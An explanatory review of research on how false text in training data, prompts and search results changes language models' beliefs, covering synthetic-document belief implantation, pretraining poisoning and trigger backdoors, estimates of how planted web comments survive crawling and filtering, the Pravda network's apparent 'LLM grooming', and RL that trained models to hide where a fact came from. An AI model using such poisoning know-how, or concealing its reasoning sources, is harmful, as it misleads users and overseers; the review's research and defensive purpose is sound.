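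Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the sources were. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed the first source's occasional false definitions more than the second source's occasional true ones. If this carries over to real text, models could readily absorb the rare errors of an outlet with a good record. The researchers raise a similar concern about widespread misconceptions, which a model can treat as reliable because so many texts repeat them.

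A possible explanation comes from how training on one text affects performance on another. Let $g_D$ be the gradient for a definition, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the error on it fastest, and $g_Q$ the gradient for a question about the same person. Training on the definition moves the weights $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ against $g_D$, which changes the error $L_Q$ on the question to approximately

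$$L_Q(\theta - \eta\, g_D) \approx L_Q(\theta) - \eta\, (g_Q \cdot g_D)$$

The more closely the gradients for a definition and its question point in the same direction, the more training on the definition helps the model answer the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared these gradients before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, and found that they were better aligned when the definition came from the reliable source. The distance between the gradients did not differ between sources, and it's unclear why the alignment arises.

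The model could instead recall a definition's source when it answers and use or ignore the definition accordingly. This is less likely, because a probe could not recover the source from the model's activations during the questions. The first stage of training seems to have affected how well the model learned the later definitions, rather than how it used them afterward.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, on the direct question about names, a third source that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source. They also worked only with toy data, in which the questions revealed exactly which source was right. The documents of Slocum and colleagues contained no such evidence against anyone, which probably explains why changing the names in them had so little effect.

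### Training a model to accept what its prompt asserts

SDF requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim placed in a tagged field of its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, each with its own set of documents. During training, every document followed a tag that contained its fact, and the model had to predict only the document. This taught it to write text in which any tagged fact is true. The training data also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one. Without these, the model often went along with the false facts even when the tag was missing.

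Sutradhar and Roger then filled the tag with facts that the model had never trained on. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B (excluding responses that cite the prompt) was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the rise came from the first 100 facts, although they describe it as roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of facts. The next hundredfold increase added 0.21, and the rate must eventually level off because it can't exceed 1. Using more than about 100 documents per fact made little further difference.

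As the number of training facts increased from 100 to 4,000, the rate rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 on false facts from two public datasets, and from 0.54 to 0.76 on the paper's own unseen facts. The model had evidently learned to accept the tag in general.

The habit holds up less well than ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) when a user challenges the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked questions that assumed the true fact, so a model had to contradict the user to maintain the false claim. Models trained with ordinary SDF, separately on each fact, were better at this for all four classes of claim. They were also better at maintaining the false claim when a user told them twice that they were wrong.

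The method looks less promising on a larger model. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but the rate was 20% or less excluding responses that cited the prompt. The model was mostly following the tag openly, as a model without this training might. The better results on an 8-billion-parameter model therefore may not carry over to more capable models.

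To stop the models from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded responses that acted on the false fact without mentioning the tag or system prompt, even in their reasoning. This raised the belief rate, which matched that of SDF on some tests. But the reward and the belief rate measure nearly the same thing, so the models may have only learned not to mention where the fact came from.

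The failed attempts show that this is a practical problem. In one run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left almost no opportunity to mention the prompt. With an earlier reward that gave credit for indirect references to the prompt, the belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78% to 93% of the responses that accepted the fact also cited the prompt. The final version was tested on different questions from those used in training, which helps only if the model did not learn a general habit of concealment.

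The Jacobian lens gives a partial check. In the model with reinforcement learning, it showed more words like "false" for the facts that the model abandoned more quickly under pressure (a correlation of −0.37), which suggests that the lens detects something relevant. The model without reinforcement learning showed no such relationship. The training also reduced these words to about a fifth of their original level for false statements that were in the system prompt but outside the tag, so it may have made the model less likely to register falsehoods in its prompt generally.

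### Prompting and training compared

The tests by Slocum and colleagues are the most direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, but the conditions were unequal. The prompted model received one system prompt, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 20 million tokens about the same claim. The challenges may also have favored fine-tuning. A prompted model has both the false claim and the instruction to doubt it in its context, so it can follow the instruction and reject the claim, while a fine-tuned model has no such text to reject.

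Slocum and colleagues tried a longer prompt with 20 earlier exchanges, eight of which endorsed the false claim, but it still did worse than SDF, especially on egregious claims. They also built scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. In these scenarios, a model prompted to pretend gave up subtle and before-cutoff claims much more readily than trained models did.

When a model had been fine-tuned on documents asserting a false claim, adding a system prompt that also asserted it did not reliably make the model more likely to endorse the claim. For egregious claims, the prompt made the model considerably less likely to endorse them, perhaps because stating an absurd claim openly makes the model more likely to examine it.

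Training can also change how much weight a model gives to its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger tested 80 false facts placed in a tag in the prompt, and found that the original Qwen3-8B still asserted the fact after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations. It did so in 47% after their document training and in 55% after reinforcement learning. The facts and their place in the prompt were the same each time, so the model drops prompted claims under rebuttal partly because of how it was trained to treat such text.

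Training does not always outweigh context when the two conflict. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a simulated web search result that described the true version in detail, the belief rate dropped substantially. They then gave the unmodified model a search result with the false version, and for most classes of claim it moved about as far toward the falsehood as the trained models had moved toward the truth. The same text had less influence when a user supplied it, and least in a system prompt. Most of the tests of prompting used system prompts, so they probably underestimate the effect of a false search result.

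It is easy to make a model repeat a false claim by prompting it, but the effect is also easy to reverse within the conversation. Fine-tuning takes far more text and works poorly for absurd claims. When it does work, the model repeats the claim without being prompted to, and arguing with it is unlikely to change its answer. When Slocum and colleagues presented well-known facts that contradicted the false claims, models fine-tuned on synthetic documents usually found some vague way to reconcile the two. Showing the models a search result that described the true version in detail was much more effective.

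## How much false text it takes, in experiments and in deployed chatbots

Researchers can measure the amount of false text as a share of the training text, such as 0.1% of all tokens, or as a number of documents, regardless of the size of the training set. For a chatbot that searches the web, they can also count the false pages among the few that the search returns for a question. A tiny share of the training text can still be a lot of text. For example, 0.001% of a trillion tokens is ten million tokens, roughly the length of 80 novels.

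### When true and false statements compete

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false. Developers use this method, called continual pretraining, to bring a finished model up to date with new text. The training text covered only 52 well-known subjects, each with a true answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts.

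At a share of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract attributes the figure of over 55% to shares of "50–100%", which overstates the effect at 50%.)

These results follow the proportions in the training text quite closely, as one would expect from a model that has learned how often each answer appears. At every dose, roughly 25–35% of the answers were ambiguous. If we take 30% as typical and exclude those answers, the false version makes up about 10% of the rest at the lowest dose, 43% at the middle one and at least 79% at the highest two. Because the 10% here describes the balance between true and false statements about the same fact, it is not comparable with 10% of a web-scale corpus.

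The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. When trained only on false statements, the models shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, though the batch size they give would allow up to a million.

The logit lens showed that the false answers gained their advantage mainly in the late layers, as Halawi and colleagues had found with false examples in a prompt. Churina and colleagues restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying activations from the clean model into the falsely trained one. After the English training, the model also answered fewer Russian questions correctly, but more of the errors were ambiguous answers rather than the false one. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents had a more uniform effect across languages, on a much larger model.

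### Small shares of a large corpus

An attacker or a careless website could never supply half of a model's pretraining data, so other researchers have tested much smaller shares. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that 0.001% of the data was false and that harmful completions rose by 4.8% as a result. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

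An increase of 4.8% is modest whether it is relative or in percentage points, and because it was measured with adversarial prompts, it is weak evidence about the answers that ordinary patients would get. The benchmark result is more worrying, because a general exam has few questions on the poisoned subjects and can easily miss the damage. If 1% of the questions were on those subjects and poisoning turned half of those answers from right to wrong, the model's score would fall by only half a percentage point.

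People mostly use models that have been through instruction tuning, which might remove false claims learned in pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by training models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, 0.1% of the text consisted of short dialogues that always favored one side of a comparison. Fifty of the comparisons were between products. The other fifty were factual, and the dialogues always favored the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models standard instruction tuning and further training on people's preferences between answers, with no planted text in either stage.

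Researchers measured the effect by asking new questions about the same pairs and checking whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. For both facts and products, the poisoned models favored the planted answer more often than clean models that had gone through the same later training. One 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

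Zhang and colleagues also found that a share of 0.001% can be enough for a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish, but they did not test false beliefs at that share. The 0.1% they used for the comparisons came to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if they divided it evenly. That is at the lower end of the one to five million tokens that Slocum and colleagues typically needed per claim.

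### Counting documents instead of percentages

Larger training sets offer less protection against false text if its absolute amount matters more than its share of the data. The best-known evidence that the absolute amount matters more comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

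Changing a model's answer about a well-known fact may take more than 250 false articles. The trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else in the training text, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it. But a false claim about the capital of France is contradicted by every text that names Paris as the capital, and a larger corpus contains more of those texts.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to a false claim. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text plus short passages that favored one brand over another (Boeing over Airbus, for example). For each of three pairs of brands, they measured how often the model preferred the planted brand on 20 new questions. They planned the experiment around planted shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Each model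 trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so we can also calculate how many planted tokens it saw. The table lists a selection of their results by number of planted tokens, with increases in percentage points over a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens (approx.) | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
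| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 260 million | 0.01% | 1.0 million | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect correlates much more closely with the number of planted tokens than with their share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of planted text and showed effects of similar size, although the shares differ tenfold. Beyond two or three million planted tokens, adding more made little difference. Sutradhar and Roger also found diminishing returns in a small run with 40 false facts,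 where the belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

The clean models had almost no preference between the brands (they chose the planted one 52% to 55% of the time), so the planted text had little to overcome. This result and those of Churina and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that the absolute amount of false text should matter most when the rest of the training text doesn't address a question or is evenly divided on it, while the balance between false and true text should matter more when the rest keeps repeating the truth. Nobody has tested this directly by planting the same number of false documents about obscure and famous facts in corpora of different sizes.

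Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the effect at the highest dose of planted text fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. With so few test questions, a difference that small is weak evidence of any effect. The effect disappeared in this model when Graf and colleagues wrote the planted text as ordinary prose without speaker labels.

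This is hard to reconcile with the persistence that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used many more comparisons and a different tuning recipe, and either could explain the difference. Training on clean text may also weaken what a model has learned from poisoned text, as it slowly did in a related test by Souly and colleagues, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Present evidence shows fairly clearly that a small amount of false text can shift a pretrained model, but it is much less clear how much of that shift remains in a finished chatbot.

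### Getting through crawling and filtering

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers put the false text straight into the training data, even when it came from the real world, like the Facebook misinformation that Tian and Rizoiu used in one of their tests. False text on the open web reaches the training data only if a crawler saves the page, software extracts the text from the page's code, and the text passes filters that remove spam, duplicates and poor writing. Developers discard most of the text they collect.

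Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one kind of text, comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, they replaced existing comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules about things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed a quality filter. The three filters together therefore let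 through 5.5%, and the whole estimate is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. (The introduction to the paper gives 0.15%.)

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl would be a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach that total only by trying every page in the archive. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). That is feasible with automation, but the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiments. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents for a false claim, which would mean trying 1.5 to 7.7 million pages. Even that range is probably too low for a claim that the rest of the web contradicts, since a planted comment averaged only 38 words.

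The estimate also counts every page that shows comments, even if the site would block or delete a planted one, because Graf and colleagues avoided posting anything on real websites. It doesn't account for commercial developers, who may filter their data differently from the makers of Dolma 3.

The filters offer little protection against false claims because they assess how a page is written, not whether it is true. One test comment claiming that there is no gravity in Australia passed the quality filter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. This step removed nearly all the gibberish that Graf and colleagues tested (1.2% survived), but 65.3% of the planted claims about brands came through. Whether a claim gets into the training data also depends heavily on how it is placed on the page. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements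 in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the ads load only when a visitor opens the page in a browser.

### The Pravda network

A chatbot with web access reads only a handful of pages for each question, so a few false pages can make up a large share of what it reads. If three of five retrieved pages repeat a false claim, that share is 60%, even if no other page on the internet repeats it. Even one false search result can sway a model, as it did in tests by Slocum and colleagues.

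Most public debate about this concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, counted about 150 sites in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the articles were really meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

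NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 5% of answers in its test supported the false claims. The paper attributes these answers to data voids, which are topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

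| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (test in April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in three styles: neutral, leading and malicious | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repetition | Stating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
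| Answers that repeat the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that link to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two studies' results are much closer on how often chatbots link to the network than on how often they repeat its claims, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts and the scoring.

The style of the prompt seems to matter most. NewsGuard uses three styles: neutral, leading and malicious. Its leading prompts assume that the claim is true and ask for details, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (he didn't; the app was never available in Ukraine). Its malicious prompts are meant to produce misinformation. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style in March 2025, but it did in a later audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral (Blachez, 2026, *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*).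 The audit tested ten false claims about the war in Iran. In English, Le Chat repeated one of the ten after neutral questions, six after leading ones and eight after malicious prompts, which asked it to write something like a news story or a social media post. NewsGuard's headline figure of 50% covers all three styles. The neutral questions alone, which are closest to those of Alyukov and colleagues, would have given 10%.

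A leading or malicious prompt also supplies the false claim itself, so a chatbot can accept it without ever having seen a Pravda page. The models tested by Chen and colleagues similarly accepted false premises in routine writing tasks. To show that the network has an effect, an audit would need to test the chatbots on matched claims that no website has published, using the same three prompt styles. NewsGuard had no such control. The closest comparison is NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), which covered false claims in the news generally. The chatbots repeated 30.9% of those claims, only slightly less than the 33.55% for claims from the Pravda network.

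Differences in scoring probably widen the gap further. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules have a separate category for refutations, so the criticism can apply only to answers that neither confirm nor refute the claim.

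Still, neutral wording doesn't explain everything. When NewsGuard asked the neutral question of whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked fewer chatbots the same question about seven weeks after NewsGuard had publicized and refuted the claim, when a search could find the refutation. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both this claim and the one about Truth Social and linked to fact-checkers.

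The 5% also comes from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times for a total of 416 answers. A single question that every chatbot got wrong every time would by itself have produced a rate of 7.7%. Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons, against 3–4% for the other chatbots. NewsGuard could not measure this variation because it put each prompt to each chatbot only once.

### Data voids or deliberate flooding

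Alyukov and colleagues sorted their questions by how much coverage the topic had received. Three were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers to these linked to a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers with such links, 20 were to very specific questions modeled on Pravda stories, and 14 were to NewsGuard's questions. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

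This argument is not very strong, because even a successful campaign would have trouble displacing major news outlets on a topic they all cover, so its effects should also show up mainly on obscure topics. The network publishes the bad page, and a chatbot uses it because of a data void. Lawfare treats both as part of the problem. It describes some failures as an unintended effect of claims that spread into search results, and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and does not seem to target gaps in coverage. That may be true, but it concerns the network's intentions more than its effects.

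A better point in their favor is that only four of the 34 chatbot answers that linked to Pravda pages used one to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, though about a third of them presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". Such answers don't endorse the claim, but they would still expose a reader to it.

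Neither explanation accounts well for the difference between Gemini and Copilot in their data. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never linked to a Pravda site, while Copilot supplied nearly all the links and rarely endorsed the claims. Gemini may have drawn on other sources that carried the same stories, or it may have fabricated its answers. Alyukov and colleagues consider fabrication unlikely because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots made the same errors, but they did not test for it.

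Neither audit shows that the network has changed what models learn in training. Both tested chatbots as people normally use them, with web search available, without comparing the same chatbot with search on and off. Some of NewsGuard's later examples almost certainly come from search. Blachez tested Le Chat in April 2026 on claims that had first spread in March, probably too late for its training data. In one case, Le Chat repeated as fact the claim that the German chancellor had bought a Boeing 747 as a "doomsday plane", and cited a fake news site registered one day before it published the story.

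Over a longer period, the Pravda network could reach training data through more respectable sources. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites. Wikipedia is a standard part of pretraining data, and its pages also rank highly in searches. The investigation raises the question of how these citations might affect models but doesn't measure the effect.

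### Audits since then

Later figures don't show a clear trend. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, compared with 52% in March. Both figures include answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim. In September 2025, Euronews (2025) reported on another NewsGuard audit in which six chatbots, including Claude and Copilot, repeated a fabricated story that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at more than 28%, based on ten claims about the news in general. Because the claims change from one audit to the next, a rise or fall may only mean that the claims became harder or easier to check. Developers have also replaced many of the models since January.

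Blocking individual sites seems to help only a little. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot linking to Pravda sites on April 22, so the change can't have been complete. The network has also kept growing. By April 2026, NewsGuard counted 370 sites, 286 of them active, and Le Chat cited one of them as its source for a false report of typhus on a French aircraft carrier.

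## What false training changes beyond the claim itself

Auditing a model by asking it about a false claim shows only how it answers that question. Training on the claim can also affect decisions that depend on it, accounts of related events, and answers on subjects that the training text never mentioned. The best-controlled evidence on decisions and related accounts comes from Tian and Rizoiu. Other experiments have found much broader changes, mostly after a different kind of training, in which the model itself gives thousands of wrong answers.

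### From a false capital to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu designed a guessing game, Guess the Capital, that turns a model's knowledge of a fact into a decision. A board shows eight cities: a country's true capital, the false one from the training text, and six others. A simple program tries to pick the capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program's rule is fixed, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

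This table shows an invented board for France, with Berlin as the injected capital. The eight cities are Paris, Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Vienna, Oslo, Cairo and Tokyo.

| Is the capital of France one of these? | Answers that fit Paris | Answers that fit Berlin | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Rome, Vienna, Tokyo | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin, Rome, Cairo, Tokyo | no | yes | no |
| Paris, Berlin, Vienna, Cairo | yes | yes | yes |
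| Madrid, Vienna, Cairo, Tokyo | no | no | no |
| Paris, Rome, Madrid, Cairo | yes | no | no |
| Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Vienna | no | yes | yes |
| Paris, Berlin, Madrid, Tokyo | yes | yes | yes |

Each city has its own pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program picks the city whose pattern has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers, so a single error doesn't change the result. In the last column, the model's answers match Paris on two of the four questions that separate Paris from Berlin, and Berlin on the other two. They have two mismatches each with Paris, Berlin and Vienna. The program breaks the tie by how confident the answers were, so it can pick Vienna even though no training text linked Vienna to France.

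The model doesn't write out its answers. Let $\ell(S)$ be the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" after the question about a group of cities $S$, and let $S^c$ be the other four cities. The answer counts as yes if

$$\ell(S) \ge \ell(S^c)$$

This comparison cancels any general tendency to prefer "true" or "false".

In the main experiment, each model was trained on 1,000 false statements per target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and its matched control was trained on 1,000 true ones. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

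| Model | Picks false capital when asked directly | False picks in game, truthful → false training | Correct picks in game, truthful → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
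| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

Judging by the direct questions, false training had almost completely replaced the true capitals. In the game, it raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over truthful training.

Much of this gap seems to come from the form of the question. The smallest Qwen model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when it had to choose among all eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favored the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained models. The training text used just five sentence templates, and Slocum and colleagues found that text with little variety teaches a model to state a claim but not to use it. More varied documents might therefore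 make the false capitals affect the model's answers in the game more, so the small increases are not a safe upper limit.

A model can pass the direct test and still make wrong decisions. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet the 0.5-billion-weight model changed its pick from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards came from these cases. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 boards.

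Other errors also increased. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but choosing the false capital accounts for only 10.3 of those points. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the two capitals and rose slightly on questions that put them together. A mixture of true and false answers would produce this pattern, as on the invented board. In a separate run with fewer false statements, Gemma got worse at both kinds of question, so it may have suffered more general damage.

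If a model writes down a false capital, that can lead it to make further false statements. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency used in a country's capital. One falsely trained model correctly answered "Chilean peso" when it gave only the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Over 231 questions put to three models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't. Only four of the questions passed strict checks that the models knew everything else they needed, so the results show that the error can spread this way but not how often it does.

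### The arson story without its number

The bushfire experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's fires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. In each of three runs, the researchers then used 12 prompts to ask for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

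The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after the false posts, 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that didn't mention arson. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching for "183" would have missed eight of the 15 answers.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that changed the number and the legal wording separately. They collected 12 answers for each condition.

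| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models learned the arson story from the wording about arrests, even when the number was correct, but never from the inflated number alone. The false wording also displaced the true account. Models trained on the wording about charges described the people as charged in at least half their answers, while models trained on the wording about arrests never did.

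Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether the harm fades as a model forgets the number. They asked for the number of people charged and compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Later in training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, mostly because the model answered 133 instead. That change corrected no decisions, since 133 is also above both thresholds, and wrong decisions overall rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The researchers take this as a sign that the model retained the idea that the number was large. That can be only part of the reason, since models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and were wrong in 68 of 96 decisions. Models trained on the corrected posts were wrong in 48 of 96.

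These are small numbers from one small model and one family of claims. The result on wording is still fairly convincing, because it appeared in all three runs and because two annotators who didn't know the training condition agreed on every label for arrests.

### When the correct answer returns but the decision doesn't

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the true statements. In one study, just leaving the false ones out of further training did not help, and the number of prompts that produced the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

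For the main correction test, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text with false capitals in place of the true ones, then corrected it by training it on the true ones. The corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so it would pass an audit. But its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. A model first trained on text with the true capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction.

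The results don't support the conclusion that the false belief survived the correction. The corrected model picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. On 696 boards, it gave the true capital in all five direct tests, but the program still picked the wrong city. The model's yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, since it favored "true" about half the time whether or not that was the right answer. Even on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together, where the false belief makes no difference, its accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for the corrected control.

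Before the correction, the falsely trained models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game. So the false training had left the skill mostly intact, and the correction destroyed it, but only in models that had first been trained on false claims. The reason is unclear. A large change to the stored facts can't be the whole explanation, because the original false training also reversed the models' answers but harmed their play far less.

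The size of this effect probably depends on the training recipe. In another study, which added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction left the falsely trained models at 82.7%, down from 88.8%, and they were higher than the controls in some runs and lower in others. When the researchers corrected Llama and Gemma, the truthfully trained controls also lost the ability to make decisions, so those runs aren't evidence of an effect of false content. The large effect therefore comes from three runs of one small model. These are enough to show that a model can return to the correct answer without fully recovering, but not that this kind of failure is common.

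### Wrong answers across many subjects

The experiments described so far used false text about a handful of facts. In other experiments, researchers trained models on wrong answers to thousands of different questions, which could teach the models a general habit of answering wrongly.

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, built a dataset to test how training on false answers affects a model more broadly. It contains about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming, each with a correct answer and explanation and a false version of both. Cho trained the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers false, then gave them standard tests. As the share of false answers rose, LLaMA 2's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 57.5% to 54.4%, 52.7%, 49.3% and finally 19.7%.

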